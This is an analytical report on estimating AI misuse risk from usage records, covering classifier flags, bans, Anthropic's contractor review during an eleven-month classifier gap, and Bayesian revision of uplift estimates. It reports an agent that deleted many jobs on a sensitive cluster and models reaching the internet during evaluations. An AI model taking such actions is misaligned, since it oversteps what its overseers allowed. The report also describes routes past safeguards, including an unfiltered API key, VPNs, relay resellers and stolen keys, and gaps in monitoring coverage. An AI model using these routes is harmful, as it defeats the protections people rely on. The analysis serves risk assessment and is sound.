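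There are reasonable arguments for the change. Good scientific software significantly helps experts with almost everything, so the old threshold might eventually have covered any useful research tool. The new threshold, whether a model can do a particular specialist's job, is also clearer than whether its help is "significant".

But risk can rise a lot before a model replaces anyone. If a model let one specialist do the work of three, a team that could recruit only one might go from a 2% chance of success to 6%, even though the model hadn't replaced its specialist. A company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it will also attract suspicion, even if the new version is better. Anthropic could address much of that suspicion by publishing its assessment of each new model under both the old and new wordings for a while.

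OpenAI's definition of Critical also leaves room for judgement. It refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples of Astra's attacks involved browser software and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that these examples were not enough, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

The new CB-2 wording came up in an outside review in September 2026. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, and the reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that it probably didn't. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

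Much of the evidence came from experts who worked with the model and found its strategic judgement and original ideas inadequate. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three had assessed its help with chemical weapons. If three in ten qualified experts would have found the model good enough to replace a specialist, a panel of three would have a 34% chance of including none of them.

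The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of RNA sequence design had understated the model's ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more tokens, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changed with it. A conservative test would set a high limit, because a low one makes an ability easier to rule out.

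The reviewers' greatest concern was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, such as its ability to act autonomously. The reviewers had only the public evidence, so their agreement can't confirm anything that Anthropic left out. They wanted Anthropic to let an outside assessor see all the data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

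## What usage records can and cannot show

Once people are using a model, its developer can replace some of the formula's assumptions with counts. These counts mainly help estimate N, M and g, which no test before release can measure. But a count is useful only if we know what total it came from and what it left out. A hundred flagged conversations could be a lot or very few, depending on how many conversations the developer checked and how often its classifier misses misuse.

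| Record | What it counts | Out of what total | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard flags | requests that a classifier found suspicious | requests the classifier checked | disguised requests, traffic with the classifier off |
| Banned accounts | accounts the company closed | accounts on its service | undetected users, people who return under another name |
| Transcript review | conversations that reviewers judged harmful | conversations the company kept and searched | deleted or overlooked conversations, projects split across many |
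| Outside threat intelligence | posts, sales and tips about misuse | unknown | people who keep quiet |
| AI-written code in malware | samples with signs of AI authorship | samples that defenders recovered | attacks nobody caught, code edited to remove the signs |

Flags, bans and transcripts come from one company's own service, so they miss everyone who uses a rival's model or runs public weights privately.

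### Flags and bans

When misuse is rare, most of the conversations flagged by even a good classifier can be false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a million is real misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of misuse but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In ten million conversations, it would flag nine of the ten cases of misuse, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations. The number of flags would therefore depend more on how many biologists use the model than on how many attackers do.

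The number of flags also changes when the company changes the classifier. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that recent models such as Fable 5 have stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. Such a change would raise the number of flags even if the same people kept asking the same questions.

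Companies may also check only a sample of their traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, lists the rates at which Anthropic monitors its own internal traffic, mainly to catch misbehavior by models rather than by people. One monitor covers 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If someone made 50 harmful requests, a 25% sample would almost certainly include at least one, while a 0.2% sample would have about a 10% chance of doing so.

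A second filter then removes likely false alarms, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it lost most of the real problems. The number of cases that reach staff could therefore be far below the number that occurred.

A ban is usually better evidence than a single flag, because the company was sure enough to act. But ban counts measure accounts rather than people, and one person can open several accounts or share one with a group. The counts also miss some suspicious users. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. Leong also describes a user who used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to try less restricted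 models after Claude refused a request. An attempt may therefore continue long after the company's record of it ends.

Flags and bans also can't show what a user intended. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", in a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A count of suspicious biology research can therefore include innocent scientists and miss the most capable attackers.

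Case studies such as those in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) give much more detail about how people misuse a model. But the company chooses which cases to publish, so the case studies can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

### Evidence from outside the company

Since at least May 2025, Anthropic has paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Nobody knows how many jailbreak discussions exist, so analysts can't turn the number they find into a rate. Sellers may exaggerate what their jailbreaks can do, and careful attackers have no reason to advertise theirs.

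Even so, one tip can reveal something that the company's own records did not. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at the firms that label its training data had used models outside their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use the models. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but it had been open for several weeks.

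Investigators can also look for signs of AI in the malware they recover, such as unusually tidy code with a comment explaining every step. This is one of the few ways to detect AI use by attackers who ran public weights or used a provider that keeps no logs. But such signs are easy to misread, because attackers can delete the comments or may have copied AI-written code from an innocent programmer. The style may also not reveal which model wrote the code, so it is hard to use as evidence about the marginal risk of any one release.

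A reliable count would still measure use rather than uplift. Suppose 40% of new malware contained AI-written code, but its developers could all have written the same code by hand. The model might have saved them time, and perhaps let them make more attempts, without making any one attempt more likely to succeed.

### The contractor review

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives a detailed example of transcript review. The company uses outside vendors to recruit people who talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and they made about 133 million exchanges between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with blocking biological classifiers, and April 2026. The classifiers ran on none of this traffic because a setting meant only for internal use had switched them off. The setting also stopped flags from being logged, so no flagged conversation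 reached a reviewer.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 threat actor, someone with only basic technical training. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check what people had typed during those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful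 uses.

The 62 transcripts were read most closely, but a malicious contractor might have been better hidden among the 378. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have routinely asked for dangerous information as part of the job. If one of the 378 transcripts was real misuse, a random sample of 30 had only an 8% chance of including it. Finding no misuse in the sample is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to about 34 transcripts of real misuse in the whole group. Even reading all 378 might not have shown whether any were misuse, because an attacker's request can look exactly like an assigned one.

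Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects serious help with a biological weapon to require repeated use over weeks. But the contractors made an average of 2,660 exchanges each, so short conversations don't rule out sustained use. Someone could have divided a project among dozens of conversations, and a search that checked each transcript separately might have found nothing wrong.

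thezvi also doubts that an attacker would need weeks of help. If only one step is holding a project back, a single conversation might be enough to solve it. This is more plausible for a trained biologist with one problem left than for a novice who needs help with everything, so the length of the conversations is better evidence about novices than about experts.

### What finding nothing can rule out

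Finding no misuse among 50,000 people doesn't show that the rate is zero. Suppose each person independently has the same probability r of misusing the model while they have access, and the review would catch every case. The chance of finding no cases among n people is:

(1 − r)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. When r is small, that gives:

r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

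With 50,000 people, the bound is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. If the true rate were higher, the review would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

No real review catches everything. If it would catch only a share s of misusers, the bound rises to 3 / (s × n).

| Share of misusers the review would catch | Upper bound on the rate | Expected misusers per 50,000 people at that rate |
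|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 17,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 8,300 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,700 | 30 |

Assuming the review would catch half of misusers is not especially pessimistic. To catch one, Sonnet 5 had to flag the conversation, Anthropic had to avoid dismissing it as internal testing or red-teaming, and the person reading it had to recognise it as misuse. If each step worked 80% of the time, the review would catch 51% of misusers.

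Anthropic could measure part of this share from the red-teaming by counting all the conversations in which red-teamers asked for dangerous biological information and calculating what fraction Sonnet 5 flagged. That fraction would probably be too high for real attackers, who have more reason to disguise their requests, but it would be better than a guess.

The bound describes the rate to expect in another group like this one, not how many of these 50,000 people misused the model. If the review was perfect, none of them did. If the review had a 50% chance of catching each misuser, it would miss all of them about 6% of the time if there were four and about 3% of the time if there were five, so a few cases could have gone unnoticed.

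The bound also covers only the time each person had access, but the formula for U uses yearly figures. If contractors stayed for three months on average, 50,000 of them would provide 12,500 years of use. With a perfect review, the upper bound would then be about 1 in 4,200 per person per year.

### Counting people instead of exchanges

A person's exchanges are closely related, so they are not independent chances to observe misuse. If a contractor has no interest in weapons, another thousand harmless questions add almost nothing to what the first thousand showed. Dividing 3 by the number of exchanges ignores this and gives a much tighter bound, about 1 in 44 million. If the vendors had given everyone twice as much work, that bound would have halved even though Anthropic had checked nobody new.

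The formula also needs the number of attempts people make. Converting a rate per exchange into that number requires knowing how many exchanges an attempt involves, which for a biological weapon might be dozens or thousands. A rate per person is much closer to what the formula needs.

Even people may not be fully independent. If a vendor with weak screening hires several members of the same group, 50,000 contractors provide less information than 50,000 unrelated people would. If misuse depended entirely on which vendor did the hiring, the sample size n would be the number of vendors.

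### From contractors to everyone else

Applying the figure of 1 in 17,000 to all of Claude's users would be a mistake. The contractors were doing paid work for a company that collected their conversations, so anyone secretly planning misuse had a good reason to use another service. The contractors probably also didn't know that the classifiers were off, so people looking for an unprotected model would have had no special reason to apply for the job. A publicly known gap in protection would attract such people.

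The bound would be loose even if the contractors were typical. Among 100 million users, a rate of 1 in 17,000 would mean about 6,000 people attempting biological misuse. The true number is probably far lower, but a sample of 50,000 people is too small to rule out a number as high as 6,000.

A review of this size can still rule out some default assumptions. If one contractor in a thousand had attempted biological misuse, a perfect review would have found about 50 cases. Finding none is strong evidence against that rate, even if the review would catch only one case in ten. But it is almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million.

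For biological weapons, the remaining uncertainty could involve a lot of expected harm. Even with a perfect review, the upper bound allows for three attackers. If access raised each attacker's chance of carrying out an attack as damaging as COVID-19 by one in 100,000, expected harm would rise by $480 million. For a crime that costs $10 million each time it succeeds, the same increase for three attackers would add only $300.

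### Why the assessed risk went up

The review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk. The review was evidence about how many contractors had tried to misuse the models. The gap was evidence about g, the effective use share, because it showed that a large group had unfiltered access Anthropic had not accounted for. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

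This can outweigh a clean review. For example, an assessor who had put the chance of a large, unnoticed gap somewhere in the company's systems at 5% might raise the chance of another to 20% after learning that one had lasted eleven months. The expected harm from unnoticed gaps would then quadruple, even if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

thezvi draws a similar conclusion about claims that someone has got past the classifiers. There is a good chance, in thezvi's view, that such a person has found a route where the classifiers don't run, rather than a jailbreak that defeats them. Red-teamers who measure how long a classifier delays them won't find such a route unless they also check where the classifier is running.

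In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised the rating to "low but not negligible", according to thezvi and to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The Next Web shortens the two ratings to "very low" and "low". Both The Next Web and thezvi add that Anthropic applied the higher rating to February as well. It is unclear how much more expected harm the higher rating implies, since thezvi knows of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low".

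Two other ratings are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low in both February and August. Its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model itself pursues harmful goals, also rose from very low to low. Anthropic attributes that change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were unrelated to the contractors.

### When a missing record looks like a zero

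With both blocking and logging off, the contractor traffic produced no flags, so in a summary of flags it would look the same as traffic with no misuse. But red-teamers were using those platforms to seek harmful answers, so the absence of flags was a warning sign. A company can easily test for this fault by sending a known harmful request through every route to the model and checking that each one produces a flag.

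Without records, a company may notice a problem only if it does visible damage. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A person who used an unlogged model to get information about weapons would cause no such visible damage in getting it.

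A search of past records can also miss incidents by leaving out the records that contain them. Anthropic (2026) scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and described three incidents in July. In August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found other transcripts involving internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

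These incidents concerned how models behaved rather than how users did, but a review of misuse could fail in the same way. The 3/n bound covers only people whose conversations were searched. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar (2026) asked which period, models and types of evaluation the first search had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The same questions apply to any count of misuse, and outsiders can't check the answers without seeing the logs.

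### The lower priority of offline monitoring

By February 2026 Anthropic had lowered the priority of offline monitoring, its scans of past conversations, because the results had not been actionable enough. That makes sense if the purpose is to find accounts to ban, but a scan that finds nothing still helps estimate the risk, because it puts an upper bound on the rate of misuse. The contractor review was a scan of this kind, and it provided a bound that eleven months without flags could not. If Anthropic scanned the full histories of 300,000 randomly chosen customers each year, using a method that catches half of any misuse, and found none, the upper bound for customers like them would be 1 in 50,000.

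Regular scans might have missed the contractor gap. Anthropic overlooked the feedback platforms in its February report, so it might have left them out of the scans too.

Anthropic has since expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of its own internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026. This should help it catch misbehaving agents, but it won't show how many customers attempt misuse.

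Anthropic can't scan customer conversations that it doesn't keep. ai.rud.is reports that the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who now have a zero-retention arrangement. Part of the reason is that Anthropic caught several attacks carried out on its customers through stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time.

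Thirty days of records would be enough to reveal many cyberattacks, but would capture only part of a slow weapons project. If someone spread 60 questions evenly over six months, Anthropic would have only about ten of them at any one time. According to ai.rud.is, some customers in highly regulated industries are likely to leave over the change. If they move to a provider that keeps no data, there will be no records of their use to search.

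## Revising an estimate with usage data

Even incomplete records can change an estimate a great deal. They can lead an assessor to lower the use share, consider a different mix of attackers and tasks, or add a route to the model that the estimate had left out. The base case, for example, assumed that every attacker gets the model's full benefit (g = 1), which gave an uplift of $200 million a year. Each percentage point of g therefore accounts for $2 million a year, and if few attackers use the model, most of the uplift disappears.

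### Replacing the default use share

Suppose investigators examine 100 attackers and find that 5 of them used the model. These data are invented, like the base case itself. The obvious estimate of g is 5%, but a sample of 100 could easily be a little unrepresentative. Bayes' rule allows for this by combining the data with a prior, which is a distribution describing what the assessor believed beforehand. A uniform prior treats every value of g between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If k of n attackers used the model, the average value of g after seeing the data is:

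(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 6 / 102 ≈ 5.9%

The estimated uplift falls from $200 million to about $12 million. The 95% credible interval for g is 2.2% to 11%, which gives an uplift of $4 million to $22 million if the other inputs are right. An assessor who still wants a conservative value for g can use 11% instead of 100%.

The choice of prior makes a modest difference here. Suppose another assessor expects heavy use and starts as if they had seen eight attackers who all used the model. The same data would give them 12.7%, or $25 million. But if investigators had examined only ten attackers and found that none had used the model, the uniform prior would give 8.3% and the second assessor's prior would give 45%. With so few cases, an assessor should publish the prior along with the result.

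The calculation also assumes that investigators can tell who used the model. If they recognise only half of AI use, the estimated share doubles to 11.8% and the uplift doubles to about $24 million, with an interval from $9 million to $45 million. If they also wrongly attribute AI use to 3% of the attackers who didn't use it, the estimated share falls back to about 6%.

The estimate also depends on how the 100 attackers came to be investigated. Investigators often learn of an attack because it succeeded, and in the base case attackers with the model succeed three times as often as those without it, so users would be over-represented among the cases. Correcting for this reduces g from 5.9% to 2% and the uplift to $4 million. If the model helps attackers avoid discovery, investigators will see too few users and the estimate will be too low. Some users may also get less than the model's full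 benefit. An attacker who only asked it to correct a ransom note would still count as one of the five.

These corrections leave out newcomers. The 200 attempts by newcomers in the earlier example would still add $60 million, five times the revised uplift from existing attackers. Whether 200 is plausible depends on how investigators chose their 100 cases. If they drew them from groups that were active before the model came out, the cases provide no evidence about newcomers. If they drew them from all attempts, 200 newcomers among 1,200 attempts should have produced about 17 users in the sample, and the chance of finding 5 or fewer would be below 1 in 2,000. A count of users can therefore limit M as well as g, provided the sample could have included newcomers.

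| Assumption about the 100 cases | Use share, g | Uplift a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data, default value | 100% | $200 million | none |
| Investigators recognise all AI use | 5.9% | $12 million | $4–22 million |
| They recognise half of it | 11.8% | $24 million | $9–45 million |
| They see only successful attacks | 2.0% | $4 million | $1.5–8 million |
| They recognise all AI use, and 200 newcomers are outside the sample | 5.9% | $72 million | $64–82 million |

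The intervals account only for sampling error from the 100 attackers, not for uncertainty about success rates, damage or the number of newcomers. The last row's interval is narrow only because the table treats 200 as a known figure.

### What misusers ask the model to do

This calculation needs a sample that includes attackers who didn't use the model, but a developer's records contain only those who did. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from all the accounts banned in that period because they had enough detail to classify what the user had done. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques,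 and recorded 13,873 actions.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, and almost as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered.

None of these percentages can serve as g, because the study included only accounts that used Claude. Assuming each account belonged to a different attacker, the study would cover 10% of attackers if 8,320 were active that year and 1% if 83,200 were.

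The percentages are more useful for deciding which tests matter. RAND's rerun gave a high success rate to an AI agent that carried out whole attacks, but few of these accounts seem to have used Claude that way. Suppose, in the base case, that attackers who use the model inside networks gain the full 2 percentage points and other users gain half a point. If 6.5% of users work inside networks, the average gain is 0.6 points, and the $12 million estimate falls to about $3.5 million. If half of them do, the average gain doubles and the estimate is about $7 million, even with the same number of users.

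The study offers some evidence of a shift in that direction. Between its first and second six months, the share of accounts the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that attackers are increasingly using AI in the later stages of an attack, which used to require more technical knowledge.

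The rating behind the 33% and 56% is a score from 0 to 100 that adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and defenders would want to know about that person. The score is a good way to decide which accounts to investigate, but the researchers warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in scores can't be converted into a rise in p1 or in expected harm.

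The rise may also have come partly from a change in which accounts entered the study. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Suppose the sample contained 100 accounts rated medium or higher in each half of the year, while the number of low-rated accounts fell from 200 to 80. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of riskier accounts stayed the same. The change in techniques makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but that change was observed in the same selected accounts.

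An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, and whether they used a chatbot, a coding tool or direct software access made no clear difference. Assessors of cyber risk who group attackers only as novices or experts may therefore miss the more important difference between people who ask for a piece of code and people who build a system that lets the AI run the operation.

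### What case studies can add

In its threat report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Greater speed and scale often mean more attempts. If a group attacks three companies in the time it once needed to attack one, the two extra attempts belong in M even though nobody new is involved. Greater depth, which roughly means getting further into a target, would raise the chance of success or the damage.

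In one case, a hacktivist apparently working alone tracked 42 target organisations and got inside at least 14. We can't infer from this that p1 is 33%, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or novel and says they aren't typical misuse. Anthropic also had no comparison group, such as similar attackers working without AI or the same hacktivist's results before using Claude. Its view that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement of uplift.

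High output can also produce little harm. A commercial propaganda network used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of the content that Anthropic identified attracted little observable engagement. The network might have found an audience later if Anthropic had not disrupted it early. Still, an estimate of harm based on the number of articles would have greatly overstated what the network had achieved by then.

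The report's five biology cases raise a different problem, because the people in them don't resemble the novices who took part in many of the trials. Clymer and colleagues' example also concerned novices, with less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic found working scientists, some in state-supported programmes, whose research on viruses or toxins could have served either medicine or weapons. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected that the people in each case either had links to a government or military in a restricted country or had deliberately hidden their location and identity.

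Scientists like these already have laboratories, colleagues and salaries. Their chance of success without AI is much higher than a novice's, and a few weeks' delay matters less to a programme that runs for years. They may gain little from an explanation of basic techniques but more from help with design or analysis. Adjusting the novices' figures can't represent these scientists, so an assessor should estimate their number of attempts, success rates and damage separately.

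The help varied considerably from case to case. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. In two others, the classifiers largely let the work proceed. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so a value of g measured on novices' requests would not apply to experts studying new compounds.

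Nobody has shown that any of the five cases was part of a weapons programme. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the company admits it can't be certain what the research was ultimately for. The scientists may not know either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

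In its report, Anthropic says that laboratory evaluations provide evidence of what the models can do but can't show that anyone would use that ability for weapons. It offers the cases as evidence of a kind that evaluations can't supply. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mistakenly applies Anthropic's statement about evaluations to the cases. The cases are evidence that state-linked researchers seek out these models and hide their identity to get them, which is reason enough to add such researchers to a risk model. Only five cases have been published, so the estimated range for the number of such researchers should be wide.

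### New routes to the model

In one of the biology cases, a single blocked request led Anthropic to a reseller serving dozens of life-science researchers. The reseller sent their traffic through US servers to get around Anthropic's regional blocks, and used a service that kept no data. Its developer also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

An assessor who had relied on regional blocks would have estimated these researchers' use share at zero. The fallback to the competitor also makes safeguards less effective as a delay, since a refusal that delays a red team for hours might delay the reseller's customers for only seconds. The help those customers then get comes from the competitor, so it belongs in an estimate for the whole industry but not in Claude's marginal uplift.

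The case also provides a rare measurement of how long a ban keeps an operator out. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. A model that assumes each ban delays a well-organised reseller by several weeks would greatly overstate the effect of bans.

Finding a new access route can change the estimate more than carefully measuring use on other routes. Suppose a reseller gives full access to the people behind 100 attempts a year, whom the assessor had counted as having none. This adds $20 million to the estimate, which is more than the $12 million estimated from the 100 investigated attackers. As with Anthropic's contractors, the important discovery is that these people have access.

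The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, partly because of resellers. One relay in the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts on his own. The hacktivist with 42 targets worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners, and vetting those owners more strictly would not have stopped it.

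Attackers can also get a model's abilities through a copy. Another company can train its own model on Claude's answers without permission, which Anthropic calls illicit distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges of this kind with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. It says its own research shows that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copying, so independent tests of this claim would be valuable. If the claim is right, some of the harm Claude makes possible will never appear in Anthropic's misuse records.

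### Applying old records to a stronger model

Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos. This may be because attackers went where the safeguards were weaker, not because few of them would use a stronger model. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

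The help available to someone blocked from the strongest models depends on the best model that will still answer them, and that model is likely to improve as companies replace old products. For example, the researcher whom classifiers had limited to Anthropic's weakest models moved to Haiku 4.5 when the company retired Sonnet 4. Uplift may therefore rise above the low level seen in past cases, even if the safeguards on the strongest models hold.

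Attackers can also change their methods faster than researchers can study them. The 832-account study ended in March 2026. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems that coordinate several AI agents. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that Google had identified, for the first time, attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human involvement. The system Google found used several AI models, which would make it hard to attribute the uplift to any one model.

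The number of attacks also appears to have risen. According to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. Experts blamed freely available tools that let AI models carry out long operations almost alone. If attempts in the base case rose by 30% to 100% and the model caused the whole increase, the extra attempts would add $90 million to $300 million a year.

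The survey results in LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) are mixed. The security firm Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks but no more critical incidents, and two others, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase in cases over the previous year. If most of the extra attacks are minor, the average damage per attack has fallen, and multiplying the new number of attempts by the old damage figure would overstate the harm. The survey also can't be used to separate the effect of one model from that of AI tools in general. These results are a good reason to widen the range for the number of attempts, though they are a poor basis for a new central value.

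Assessors can widen an estimate by giving old cases less weight. If they count each of the 100 investigated attackers as a tenth of a case, the data are equivalent to half a user among ten attackers. With the uniform prior, the estimated use share rises from 5.9% to 12.5%, and its 95% interval widens to between 1% and 35%. At the base case's success rates, the uplift is $25 million, with a range of about $2 million to $70 million. The one-tenth weight is a judgement, which assessors could improve by checking how well the use share of earlier models predicted that of their successors.

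Discounting the data widens only the range for the use share. A stronger model may also raise the chance of success, attract more existing attackers and bring in newcomers. These changes are likely to happen together, so the assessor can represent them with a few scenarios. In the invented example below, tests show that a new model raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%.

| What happens after release | Probability | Use share, g | Newcomers' attempts, M | Uplift a year |
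|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays as it was | 50% | 5.9% | 0 | $24 million |
| More existing attackers take it up | 35% | 30% | 0 | $120 million |
| More take it up, and newcomers join | 15% | 30% | 200 | $220 million |

The average is $87 million, more than three times the estimate that combines the new success rate with the old use share. The probabilities are guesses, but keeping the old share is also a guess, because it gives the first row a probability of 100%.

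Some findings should transfer to a new model better than others. Resellers and stolen keys can provide access to it much as they did to the old one, so those routes can reasonably stay in the estimate until the developer closes them. Evidence about how quickly banned users return should also stay useful for a while. The use share and the mix of tasks depend more on what the model can do, and the number of newcomers may depend on it most.

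Once there are usage data for the new model, the assessor can use the discounted data as the prior. Suppose investigators examine another 100 attackers and find that 20 used the new model. With the old cases at one-tenth weight, the combined estimate is 19.2%, much closer to the 20% in the new sample than the 12.9% that full weight would give. The developer can get usage data sooner by releasing the model to a limited group first, but a group chosen for its trustworthiness will provide little evidence of how many attackers want access.
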